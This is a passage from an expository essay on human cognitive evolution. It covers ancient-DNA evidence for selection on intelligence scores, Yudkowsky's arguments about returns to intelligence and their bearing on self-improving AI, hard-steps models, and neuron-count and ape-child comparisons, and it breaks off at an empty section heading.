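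David Reich, whose laboratory ran the study, doubts that population growth explains the Bronze Age change. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, he argued that selection can act on an advantage of half a percent even in populations of 1,000 or 10,000, and that among a million people every possible mutation turns up within a few generations. The first point is right, but his own figures don't support the second. With 30 new mutations per child and three billion DNA letters, a mutation at any particular letter would appear about once in 100 generations among a million people, and once in 10,000 generations among 10,000. Population growth could therefore have mattered a lot for traits that need one specific mutation, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult. It matters much less for intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants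 that people already had.

### Scores for intelligence rose

To study such traits, geneticists use a polygenic score, which adds up many variants, each weighted by its statistical link to the trait in people living today:

score = *w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂ + *w*₃*G*₃ + …

A person's genetic score for a trait is the sum of *G* × *w* across variants, where *G* is the number of copies of a variant that the person has (0, 1 or 2) and *w* is the variant's weight. After allowing for changes in ancestry, Akbari and colleagues found that the average score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years. The average score also rose by 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income, while it fell by 0.74 for schizophrenia and 1.04 for body fat.

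But the variants with the clearest evidence of selection did not affect the mind any more than other variants did. For each type of trait, the table shows the share of heritability that comes from those variants, divided by their share of all variants. A value of 1 means they contribute no more than expected. The last column is a test of whether selection was stronger in the Bronze Age than before, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

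| Type of trait | Share relative to expectation (95% range) | Bronze Age speed-up (Z-score) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood, immunity and inflammation | 5.68 (3.12–8.24) | 3.96 |
| Heart and metabolism | 2.07 (1.27–2.87) | 3.58 |
| Behaviour | 1.23 (0.99–1.46) | 1.96 |
| Mental, psychiatric and nervous system | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) | −0.61 |

Mental, psychiatric and nervous-system traits show no signal. Behavioural traits are borderline, which matters because Akbari and colleagues describe test results, schooling and income as behavioural.

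Both findings can be true because these traits depend on so many variants. Suppose that *M* variants have equal effects on a score and each has a frequency of 50 percent. To raise the average score by *D* standard deviations, each helpful variant has to become more common by

*D* / (2√(2*M*)).

If 5,000 variants contribute equally to a rise of 0.74 standard deviations, the frequency of each one increases from 50 to 50.37 percent in 10,000 years. That corresponds to a selection coefficient of about 0.009 percent, a hundredth of the median among the variants that the study identified. The typical error in measuring the coefficient for a single common variant is 0.17 percent, about twenty times larger than the effect. The list of selected variants therefore contains mainly those with large effects, and immune traits have many of these. Averaging over 5,000 independent variants reduces the error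 to 0.17/√5,000, or 0.0024 percent, which is small enough to reveal a trend.

The real data fit this explanation. The three cognitive and social trends disappear only after 449 to 1,056 places in the genome are removed from the analysis, compared with 79 for light skin, where a single gene accounts for about half of the change.

The same reasoning helps explain why the table shows no clear Bronze Age speed-up for mental traits, even though Reich told the Dwarkesh Podcast that selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. He put the rate in that period at the equivalent of two standard deviations in 10,000 years and said selection was undetectable afterward. The speed-up figures depend on the 5 percent of variants most likely to have come under stronger selection, so a change spread thinly over thousands of variants would mostly not show up in them.

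### What the scores can tell us about ancient minds

A rise of one standard deviation in the score predicts a much smaller rise in intelligence, because the score is only weakly correlated with test results. The podcast host took the result to mean that the average person had moved up to the 85th percentile, which is roughly true of the score. But if the score and test results had a correlation of 0.3, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would predict a rise of 0.22 standard deviations in test results, or about three IQ points. Variants that the score misses could have added to this change or offset it.

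Migration is the most obvious source of error. If one population replaces another, the average score can change even if a higher score gave nobody an advantage. The score for height, for example, had an extremely significant trend that vanished once Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry. The trend for schooling survived the correction. It also appeared when they repeated the analysis with weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history has nothing to do with migrations into Europe. A third version used studies that compare members of the same family, which rules out differences in ancestry between families. All three of its tests found a trend in the same direction, but with p-values of 0.016 to 0.029, far short of the standard the team used for its main results.

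The trait that selection favoured is harder to identify, because there were no schools or intelligence tests for most of the period. Akbari and colleagues split the genetic influences on schooling into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, and found trends in both, with no significant difference between them. Many of the variants also affect obesity, diabetes and walking pace, so selection on metabolism could have changed the intelligence score as a side effect. Reich suggests the underlying trait may be a tendency to plan ahead or put things off. In Iceland, the genetic score for schooling fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation over the last century, and the decline disappears after allowing for the age at which women had their first child.

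The score for brain volume showed no trend. Skulls seem to have become smaller since the Ice Age, but the ancient DNA provides no evidence that directional selection on brain size caused this, or that selection raised the cognitive scores by making brains larger.

A score can also fail when geneticists apply it to other populations. Most variants in a score are only markers that sit near the variants with a real effect. Hawks points out that a marker can be correlated with the causal variant in one population but not in another, including a past one. Even a causal variant may have a different effect in a different society. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide a genetic effect, reveal it or reverse it. For instance, a variant that helps children to sit still might improve test results in a country with compulsory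 schooling but make no difference, or do harm, among people who hunt for a living.

*Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, a press release from the Broad Institute, one of the institutions behind the research, likewise states that the analysis cannot explain why a variant was useful when it first arose. There is good evidence that selection acted on some combination of variants that matters for test results today. It may have favored intelligence itself, but the data cannot distinguish this explanation from the others.

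### Differences between living groups

The study does not show that any living group is genetically more intelligent than another. Its method removes differences in ancestry to measure change over time, so its results do not compare groups. Comparing the raw scores would not show this either, because they are less accurate for people who are genetically and culturally more distant from the mostly European people in the original studies.

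People have used the results for this purpose anyway. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) describes how the writer Emil Kirkegaard, nine days after a draft of the study appeared, concluded that ancient hunter-gatherers had been much less intelligent than farmers. Reich says that Europe's hunter-gatherers had an average score three standard deviations below today's, and that the early farmers' average was about the same as today's. He attributes the gap to migration, not selection, and the scores are least reliable for this kind of comparison. According to the essay, the checks geneticists have developed, such as family studies and corrections for ancestry, count against a genetic explanation of racial gaps in test results.

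In *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* (2026), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer rejects another common argument, that populations must differ in intelligence because they differ genetically in so many ways. He calls it scientifically empty because general diversity is not evidence about a particular trait. Ancient DNA doesn't support the argument either. Barton and colleagues found that selection changed complex traits in similar ways at both ends of Eurasia, and very few ancient genomes from Africa exist because DNA decays faster in warm climates.

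### Modern minds came first

The selection that Akbari and colleagues measured came too late to have created the human mind. According to Reich, the ancestors of almost everyone alive today belonged to one population about 70,000 years ago. Its descendants in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming independently, all within the last 12,000 years or so. These groups must have inherited the abilities needed for farming, like those needed for language, from before they separated. Reich thinks that farming had to wait for the unusually stable climate after the Ice Age.

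Other genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. If a decisive mutation had spread to all of humanity in the last 100,000 to 200,000 years, everyone alive would share an ancestor from that period in some part of the genome. In 2016, Reich's group looked for such parts and found none where the shared ancestor lived more recently than about 400,000 years ago. The search would not have detected changes in many variants at once, so it is stronger evidence against a decisive late mutation than against gradual improvement.

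The later change in the scores was also modest compared with the differences between individuals. If the average rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the spread stayed the same, about 23 percent of people 10,000 years ago had a higher score than the average person of the same ancestry today. Selection made these high scores more common. The strongest selection on the intelligence score came thousands of years after farming began, which suggests that new ways of life changed what selection favoured, rather than selection causing the new ways of life.

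If there was a biological threshold for general intelligence, people had therefore crossed it before they spread across the world. Recent selection might have helped some societies develop a little faster, but it cannot explain why farming and cities appeared on several continents after such a long delay.

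## What does accelerating growth imply about the returns to intelligence?

Natural selection favours a change to the brain only if its carriers leave more offspring. The growth of hominin brains is therefore indirect evidence about the returns to intelligence, which are the extra problem-solving ability (the cognitive return) and extra reproductive success (the fitness return) from each further improvement to the brain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that neither return can have fallen steeply during human evolution. This matters to him because an AI system that improves itself would soon stall if each improvement were much less useful than the last.

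### Why brains grew instead of shrinking

The argument starts from the fact that an animal can spend an extra calorie on its brain, its immune system or any other organ. If that calorie did more for reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour individuals that spent more on the immune system, until an extra calorie brought the same benefit in every organ. Yudkowsky assumes that species are usually close to this balance.

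Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. The species could then evolve a smaller brain that does the same work, or a brain of the same size or larger that does more. Yudkowsky compares this to more efficient light bulbs. People whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on light, but people with dim rooms may light so many more that they spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. He thinks hominin brains became more efficient, yet they grew and used more energy. He concludes that extra neurons still added a good deal to thinking, and that better thinking still added a good deal to reproductive success.

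A simple model shows how far this argument reaches. Let *V* be brain volume, *q* the mental work that each cubic centimetre does, and *c* the reproductive cost of feeding it. Suppose that each 1 percent increase in mental work lowers the benefit of the next unit of work by *d* percent. At the best brain size, one more cubic centimetre brings exactly as much as it costs:

*q* × (*qV*)^(−*d*) = *c*, and so *V* = (*q*^(1−*d*) / *c*)^(1/*d*).

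| How steeply returns fall (*d*) | Brain size if efficiency doubles | Brain size if the cost halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 4 |
| 1 | unchanged | × 2 |
| 2 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

As brains become more efficient, they grow only if *d* is below 1, so Yudkowsky is right that steeply falling returns would have made them shrink. But returns could still have fallen less steeply. At a *d* of 0.5, brains grow even though doubling the mental work lowers the value of the next unit by 29 percent.

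The last column is a bigger problem for the argument. Meat, cooking and shared childcare may all have made brains easier to feed, and when that happens, brains grow no matter how steeply returns fall. Brain growth is evidence about returns only to the extent that better algorithms caused it. Yudkowsky thinks they did, since a mere increase in size would have happened much sooner. But an energy shortage would also explain the delay.

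The argument also gives little evidence about how intelligence depends on brain size. In *New report*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky calls brain growth evidence about fitness returns and "not ... direct evidence about an intelligence scaling factor from brain size". The argument does refute the pessimistic view that each step up in ability requires exponentially more hardware, since hominins reached human intelligence after their brains grew about fourfold, not a hundredfold.

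### Returns per year and returns per unit of selection

In his second argument, Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had become ten times harder to find, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. He admits that named species are arbitrary markers, but says that brain sizes, tools and the anatomy of the throat all seem to have advanced at a steady or somewhat increasing rate. This is a fair description of brain growth measured in cubic centimetres, but probably not of percentage growth.

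Even a genuine acceleration could have two causes. Let *C* be problem-solving ability and *P* the total amount of selection on brains so far. Then

d*C*/d*t* = d*C*/d*P* × d*P*/d*t*,

that is, the speed of improvement equals the return on each unit of selection multiplied by the intensity of selection. Suppose that ability rises by 10 units in one million years and by 20 in the next. If selection was equally intense throughout, the return doubled. If selection became twice as intense, the return stayed the same, and if it became four times as intense, the return halved.

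Yudkowsky thinks that selection on hominin brains almost certainly did intensify. Scorpions compete partly through their armour, whereas hominins competed increasingly through their brains as they came to use them for more. He therefore concedes that intensifying selection with constant returns would be enough to explain accelerating growth. Rising returns would also explain it, but he says we cannot strongly conclude that they occurred.

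This concession also weakens the case for a threshold. In the equation, a threshold within the brain would be a stretch where d*C*/d*P* is unusually high. If stronger selection can explain the acceleration, the acceleration is not evidence of such a stretch. There may have been one anyway, but we can't measure *C* or *P* from skulls. Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI does not depend on a threshold. Unlike brains, which selection improves from outside, a self-improving AI would use each gain in ability to find the next, so its progress could accelerate even at constant returns.

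### How little could each improvement have been worth?

Yudkowsky argues that returns cannot have fallen very far, because mutations with small advantages rarely spread. As in the earlier calculations, a new mutation with an advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of succeeding, and its spread through a population of *N* takes about

2 × ln(*N*) / *s* generations.

For an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000, the formula gives 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. The version used for the language mutation counts two copies of the genome per person, which gives 921. The table applies his formulas to smaller advantages, with generations of 25 years.

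| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 260,000 | 6.6 million |

A mutation with an advantage of 0.01 percent would nearly always disappear. If it survived, it would need almost all the time since the split from chimpanzees to spread through the population. Yudkowsky infers that each improvement that did spread must have given a fairly large advantage. He argues that returns to intelligence could not have collapsed even if recent genetic change sped up a hundredfold, as Hawks's team proposed.

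The case is even stronger if we combine the formula with the supply of mutations. As in the calculation behind the 2007 claim, a population produces 4*Nus* successful mutations per generation, where *u* is the chance that a copy of the genome has a useful new mutation. Each adds *s*, so the total advantage grows by 4*Nus*² per generation. If the typical improvement became a tenth as valuable, progress would be a hundred times slower unless the population grew or useful mutations became more common.

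The time mutations take to spread also explains why the human brain still resembles a chimpanzee's. If mutation B helps only individuals who already have mutation A, it cannot spread until A is common. If each mutation takes 875 generations to spread, about 320 could spread in sequence in seven million years. Stronger selection can spread more unrelated mutations at once, but a complicated new organ needs a long chain of dependent ones. Yudkowsky therefore thinks selection on hominin brains could have been far stronger than on ape brains without producing a brain that looks very different.

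But the formulas describe one new mutation spreading from a single carrier to everyone. A trait that depends on thousands of existing variants can change with far weaker selection on each variant, as with the rise in the European intelligence score. Over longer periods, new mutations must replace the variants that disappear, but these mutations can also be nearly neutral. The formulas set a firm minimum only for a small number of mutations with large effects, and the genetic evidence favours many small changes.

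### Large prizes for small gains

The minimum also applies to reproductive advantage, not to problem-solving. Suppose a mutation improves problem-solving by *g*, and each unit of problem-solving adds *v* to reproductive advantage, so that *s* = *v* × *g*. Problem-solving then improves by 4*Nu* × *v* × *g*² per generation. If *v* quadruples, *g* can halve without slowing the improvement.

Sexual selection is one way that *v* could become large. Suppose a man who is 1 percent better at solving problems finds 1 percent more food. If women strongly prefer the cleverest man in the group, the same small difference might double his number of children. A machine that works out the shapes of proteins gets no such disproportionate reward for being slightly better than its rivals. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection would inflate the fitness return, and that any such effect makes the human case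 less relevant to AI.

Competition for status or allies could have the same effect, as could conflict between groups. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, however, arms races between individuals used too many resources to last.

Yudkowsky calls the idea that small cognitive gains brought such large rewards a "baroque" interpretation of the record. But he believes that hominin competition increasingly depended on intelligence, which means that *v* rose. He considers the possibility that selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. If *v* rose a thousandfold, the gain per mutation could fall to about a thirtieth of its earlier size while ability kept improving at the same pace. So if selection did intensify greatly, the record is compatible with falling cognitive returns as well as constant ones.

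### One surviving species

If returns had fallen sharply, Yudkowsky would also expect several species to be nearly as intelligent as the leader, because each further step would take the leader so long that the others could catch up. For example, if full grammar were much harder to evolve than a protolanguage of words without grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to reach protolanguage while hominins were still evolving grammar. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has outdone all the others, but only one species has human intelligence.

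But chimpanzees would catch up only if selection pushed them in the same direction, and there is little sign that it did. The species that did face similar selection kept up. Neanderthals seem to have been near-equals of *Homo sapiens*, and Denisovans may have been close as well, though much less is known about them. An observer 50,000 years ago would have seen several fairly similar hominins, much as Yudkowsky would predict if returns were falling.

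Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the first species to become the dominant tool-user may prevent others from taking that role, by occupying the niche or driving rivals to extinction. A slight advantage or an early start, rather than a large gap in ability, could then leave a single survivor, so having only one such species today is weak evidence about the returns to intelligence.

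### When brains stopped growing

The same reasoning about energy gives a less favourable result for the last 300,000 years, when human brains seem to have stopped growing and then shrunk. If they became more efficient in that period, the model above would put *d* at 1 or higher, a possibility Yudkowsky notes in a footnote. Brains that shrank because they became more efficient need not be less intelligent, but the shrinkage would mean that either the cognitive return on size or the fitness return on cognition had levelled off.

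Another possible reason is that babies' heads could not get any larger. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit was decisive, since many people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived childbirth, and Neanderthals may have had even larger brains. He infers that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains.

None of this shows that problem-solving stopped improving or stopped being useful. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than an average person's, but he did far more than twice as much scientific work. He had only one child, so the fitness return on his abilities was low. At best, we can use fossils and genes to measure fitness returns, and natural selection may have stopped favoring abilities that would be very useful for designing a better mind.

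### Evolution and engineering

To apply the argument to AI, Yudkowsky has to relate the difficulty of evolving intelligence to the difficulty of building it. He argues that engineering should be easier at every stage, because engineers can plan ahead. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are very efficient but almost never evolve, since half a wheel is of little use. By his formulas, natural selection is like a car industry in which each 2 percent improvement to an engine has a 4 percent chance of being adopted, and adoption takes a thousand generations.

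He then imagines that engineers need eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He grants that the early stages might be especially easy for engineers, but sees no evidence for this.

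The comparison uses years as a measure of difficulty, but only a small part of natural selection has ever been for intelligence, as Shulman and Bostrom note. Better brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Evolution may have taken so long to reach *Homo erectus* mainly because selection seldom favoured greater intelligence, not because the early improvements were hard to find.

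### Could the human path have been a fluke?

Human history is also a biased sample because of an observation selection effect: only planets where intelligence evolves have anyone to observe the outcome. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence to one where only one in 10^1000 does. In both, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

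Philosophers disagree about what observers can infer in such cases. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people will exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads, but only 1 percent would be after tails, so the odds are now 100 to 1 for heads. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. You should then have started with odds of 100 to 1 for tails, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes the odds even.

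The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours a universe where intelligence evolves easily, because such a universe contains far more observers. Many people find it suspicious that this conclusion holds almost regardless of the biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, researchers can't infer how easily intelligence evolves from the fact that humans evolved, so they need evidence that observers on some planets would not see.

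Abilities that evolved more than once are one such kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex learning and tool use separately from the human line, so it did not take extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal. But only hominins went on to evolve human intelligence, so this evidence does not cover the period when hominin brains grew.

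### Hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifespan. He argued that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should probably have appeared on a younger Earth, and that if it usually takes far longer than a planet has, the few successes should come late. He concluded that human evolution had to pass one or two hard steps. A later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines these as steps that were unlikely to happen in the time available. One of Carter's original candidates was "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

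Yudkowsky explains the consequence with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or even a hundred hours on average. Nearly all of them fail. Those who succeed will have spent about as long on a hundred-hour lock as on a ten-hour one, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. For *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. Among the successes, the dates of the steps are spread like *n* random points in *T*, with an average gap of *T*/(*n* + 1). The chance that a particular gap is shorter than *x* is

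1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ ≈ *nx*/*T*.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years. If there were five hard steps in that period, the average gap between steps would be about 900 million years, and the chance that a given gap is shorter than six million years would be about half a percent. Yudkowsky concludes that apes evolved into humans too quickly for that change to be a plausible hard step. Shulman and Bostrom say only that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees.

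The more cautious version is right, because observers cannot exist before the last hard step, and if they appear soon after it, it will look recent to them however hard it was. To judge how hard the step was, we need to know how long it had been possible. If any clever animal could have made it, the ancestors of apes, elephants and dolphins may have missed it for tens of millions of years. If only an upright, tool-using ape could have made it, the wait was a few million years, which would be very short for a hard step.

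In either case, the model rules out a long series of unlikely improvements in hominins. Observation selection can hide one lucky step near the end, but it could not have made hundreds of improbable mutations occur in quick succession. It could still hide a step that a planet gets only one chance at, because that kind of luck would not show up in the timing. For example, the first nervous system to evolve might take over every niche, so that everything later depends on whether its design can be scaled up.

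*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) questions whether human evolution depended on any very unlikely "hard steps". It considers five common candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, but that may be because the first success prevented later ones, or because other lineages made the same step and died out without a trace. The paper suggests that human-like intelligence may even have evolved several times among hominins before one species stopped others from evolving it.

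Mills and colleagues explain the long wait for humans to evolve by changes in the environment. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or about 9 percent of Earth's history. They present this explanation as a testable alternative to hard steps and do not claim to have disproved them.

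The economist Robin Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, replies that Mills and colleagues leave the timing unexplained. The major changes in the history of life are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps about as long as the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts both facts, but without hard steps they look like a coincidence. By Mills and colleagues' figures, the gaps between the five candidate steps average 840 million years, close to the 900 million the model predicts. Oxygen also cannot explain why humans appeared only in the last fraction of the 400 million years in which they could have breathed the air.

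## How different are humans and chimpanzees as individual thinkers?

The arguments about returns and hard steps assume a large gap in ability between apes and people, but part of that gap comes from people working together. No single person could design and build an airliner from raw materials, for example. To find out how much of the gap comes from individual brains, researchers have counted brain cells and given apes and young children the same tests.

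### Counting neurons

For decades, textbooks stated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, though apparently nobody had counted them. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls asking senior neuroscientists in 2007 where the figure came from, and none could name a source.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent had by then invented a method for counting brain cells called the isotropic fractionator. As *All brains are made of this* explains, they grind up a piece of preserved brain in detergent, which breaks the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in a few drops of the liquid lets them calculate the number of cells in the whole piece. A stain that marks only neurons then shows what share of the cells are neurons.

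Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009, *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*) used the method on the brains of four men. BioNumbers lists the result as 86.06 billion neurons, give or take 8.12 billion (*Overall non-neuronal/neuronal ratio in adult brain*). Because the sample was only four brains, the true average for men could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion. Goriely (2024, *Eighty-six billion and counting*) asked whether anyone really knows the number. Lent (2025, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*) defended it against criticism of the sample size and the method.

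The count matters because brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. Herculano-Houzel found that brain mass *M* rises with the number of neurons *N* according to

*M* = constant × *N*ᵇ,

where *b* is about 1.55 in rodents and 1.06 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, because its neurons also get bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy. The table compares the human count with what these rules predict for a brain of 1.5 kilograms. Each part of the brain has its own rule, so the predicted parts need not add up to the predicted total.

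| Neurons (billions) | Rodent brain, predicted | Primate brain, predicted | Human brain, counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Its total number of neurons is close to that predicted for a primate brain of its size, but mainly because of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that contains four-fifths of the neurons. The cortex has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. There is no sign that human brain tissue is unusually rich in neurons.

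In a later chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel predicts that the chimpanzee brain has 28 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. The human cortex has twice as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

However, the total number of neurons alone cannot explain intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza et al., 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number, but all except about 6 billion were in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel therefore thinks that neurons in the cortex matter most. The pilot whale could be a counterexample, depending on how its neurons are counted. One method gives its cortex more than 37 billion neurons, over twice the human number, while a prediction based on the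 isotropic fractionator gives about 3 billion.

### An ordinary brain of extraordinary size

Comparisons of brain size with body size seem to show the opposite. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) used data from living non-human primates to predict brain volume from body weight and ancestry. They predicted a brain of 438 cc for a primate with the body weight of a human. The human average, which they took from fossils, was 1,478 cc, or 238 percent more.

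Both findings can be true because Herculano-Houzel compared neuron count with brain mass, while Miller and colleagues compared brain size with body weight. The human brain has roughly the number of neurons expected in a 1.5-kilogram primate brain, but it is more than three times as large as expected for a primate weighing about 57 kilograms. When Miller and colleagues ignored body weight, humans no longer stood out statistically from other primates, whose brains vary widely in size.

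Researchers still disagree about whether the human brain is unusually large for our body size. Azevedo's team calculated that it is only 10 percent larger than expected for a primate of human weight. Miller and colleagues object that this calculation ignored how the species are related and included humans in the data used to predict the human value. Herculano-Houzel suggests that great apes are the exception, with bodies too large for their brains. That may be true of gorillas, but a chimpanzee weighs no more than a person and has less than a third of the brain volume.

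The growth was also exceptionally fast. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, compared 1,504 mammals and estimated that relative brain size changed at 23 times the background mammalian rate on the branch leading to humans. But relative brain size had already been rising in primates for more than 55 million years, so the human line sped up an old trend. Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex is about as large as one would expect from the size of the rest of the brain.

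### Brain size and performance across species

In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared how well different primates had done on laboratory tests and found that absolute brain size predicted performance better than relative brain size did. Capuchin monkeys, for example, have larger brains for their bodies than gorillas, but gorillas did better on the tests.

Evan MacLean and colleagues extended the comparison in 2014 to 567 animals from 36 species, including birds, rodents, dogs and elephants. In one test, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then used a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. In the other test, they hid food several times under one cup and then moved it to another while the animal watched. Absolute brain volume was again the best predictor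 of performance. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, but species that live in larger groups did not.

Two years later, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did as well as great apes in the tube test, although their brains are a small fraction of the size. This suggests that the number of neurons matters more than brain volume, since crows and ravens have very densely packed neurons.

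Researchers cannot confidently extend such comparisons to humans. Herculano-Houzel estimates that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and that humans have about three times as many as gorillas. If ability rose by the same amount with each tripling, humans would be only as far ahead of gorillas as gorillas are of baboons. Herculano-Houzel expects larger gains from the second tripling, because neurons work in combination, and thinks there might be "a thresholding effect" once processing reaches some critical point. This is a conjecture, and researchers cannot check it with the tube test, because ravens and apes already score close to 100 percent, leaving little room for humans to do better.

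### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Esther Herrmann and colleagues made the best-known direct comparison in 2007. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans, and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tests covered space, quantities, and cause and effect. The social tests covered learning by watching, communication, and understanding what others see or intend.

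| Average score | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Children and apes differed most in social learning. After watching someone get a reward out of a tube, most children copied the solution and most apes did not. Herrmann's team concluded that young children have a special set of skills for learning from others, rather than greater general intelligence, and that these skills later give them access to everything people in their culture know.

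That conclusion depends on the equal physical scores, which may hide a difference in how fast the two species learn. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, collect experiments in which the task has nothing social about it:

| Task | Other primates | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd one out of three objects (90% correct) | Chimpanzees: 2,208 trials; monkeys: 3,508 | Ages 3 to 5: 203 trials; age 6: 96 |
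| Learning to tell sequences apart (90% correct) | Macaques: 400 trials | 30 trials |
| Recalling where six numerals flashed on a screen | Chimpanzees: 65% correct | 80% correct |
| Remembering cards in a matching-pairs game | Chimpanzees and macaques: fewer than 4 cards | More than 12 cards |

The chimpanzees in the numeral test had practised for a year. With five numerals instead of six, they did about as well as people. Humans are well ahead on most other tasks. A general advantage in learning and memory could also explain much of Herrmann's social result, because someone who learns by watching has to keep up with the demonstrator and cannot choose when to see a step again. In another experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchins copied the first two stages of a puzzle box, but only children aged three and four copied the third.

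### Human subjects have been raised in human culture

The most serious problem with all these comparisons is that the species differ in upbringing as well as in biology. A child of two and a half has spent its whole life with people who talk, point and hand it things, and it is tested by a member of its own species, often with a parent in the room. Herrmann's chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries, many as orphans, and were tested by humans. The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have argued that such studies cannot attribute a difference in social skills to evolution. A 2011 study led by Jamie Russell supports them, since apes raised in close contact with people did better on social tests than apes with an ordinary captive upbringing.

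In one project, a bonobo and a child had similar experience with language from an early age. Both heard spoken English and had a keyboard of symbols. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that the child's utterances averaged 1.91 morphemes (units of meaning, such as a word or a plural ending) at age two and 3.19 nine months later, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". But it had trouble with requests for two things at once, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". This is only one animal and one child, but the gap was large and grew, so upbringing alone is unlikely to explain it.

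The reverse experiment, raising children without any culture, would be unethical. The nearest natural case comes from Nicaragua, where new schools in the late 1970s brought together deaf children who had no common language. Within a few years, they and the younger children who joined them had created a sign language with its own grammar. No group of apes has done anything similar, so children evidently have some capacity for language that apes lack.

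Culture still supplies much of what tests measure as individual ability. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers, and Pirahã adults have difficulty recalling exact quantities above about three. Children elsewhere can do this once they have learned to count. Words also help with reasoning about relations. Children under four often cannot match one pair of identical objects to another pair unless someone gives them a word such as "same". Chimpanzees trained to use a plastic token for "same" can solve such problems too. An educated adult who beats an untrained chimpanzee at analogies therefore has both a better brain and better tools for thinking, and the score does not show how much each contributes.

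### What apes have recently turned out to be able to do

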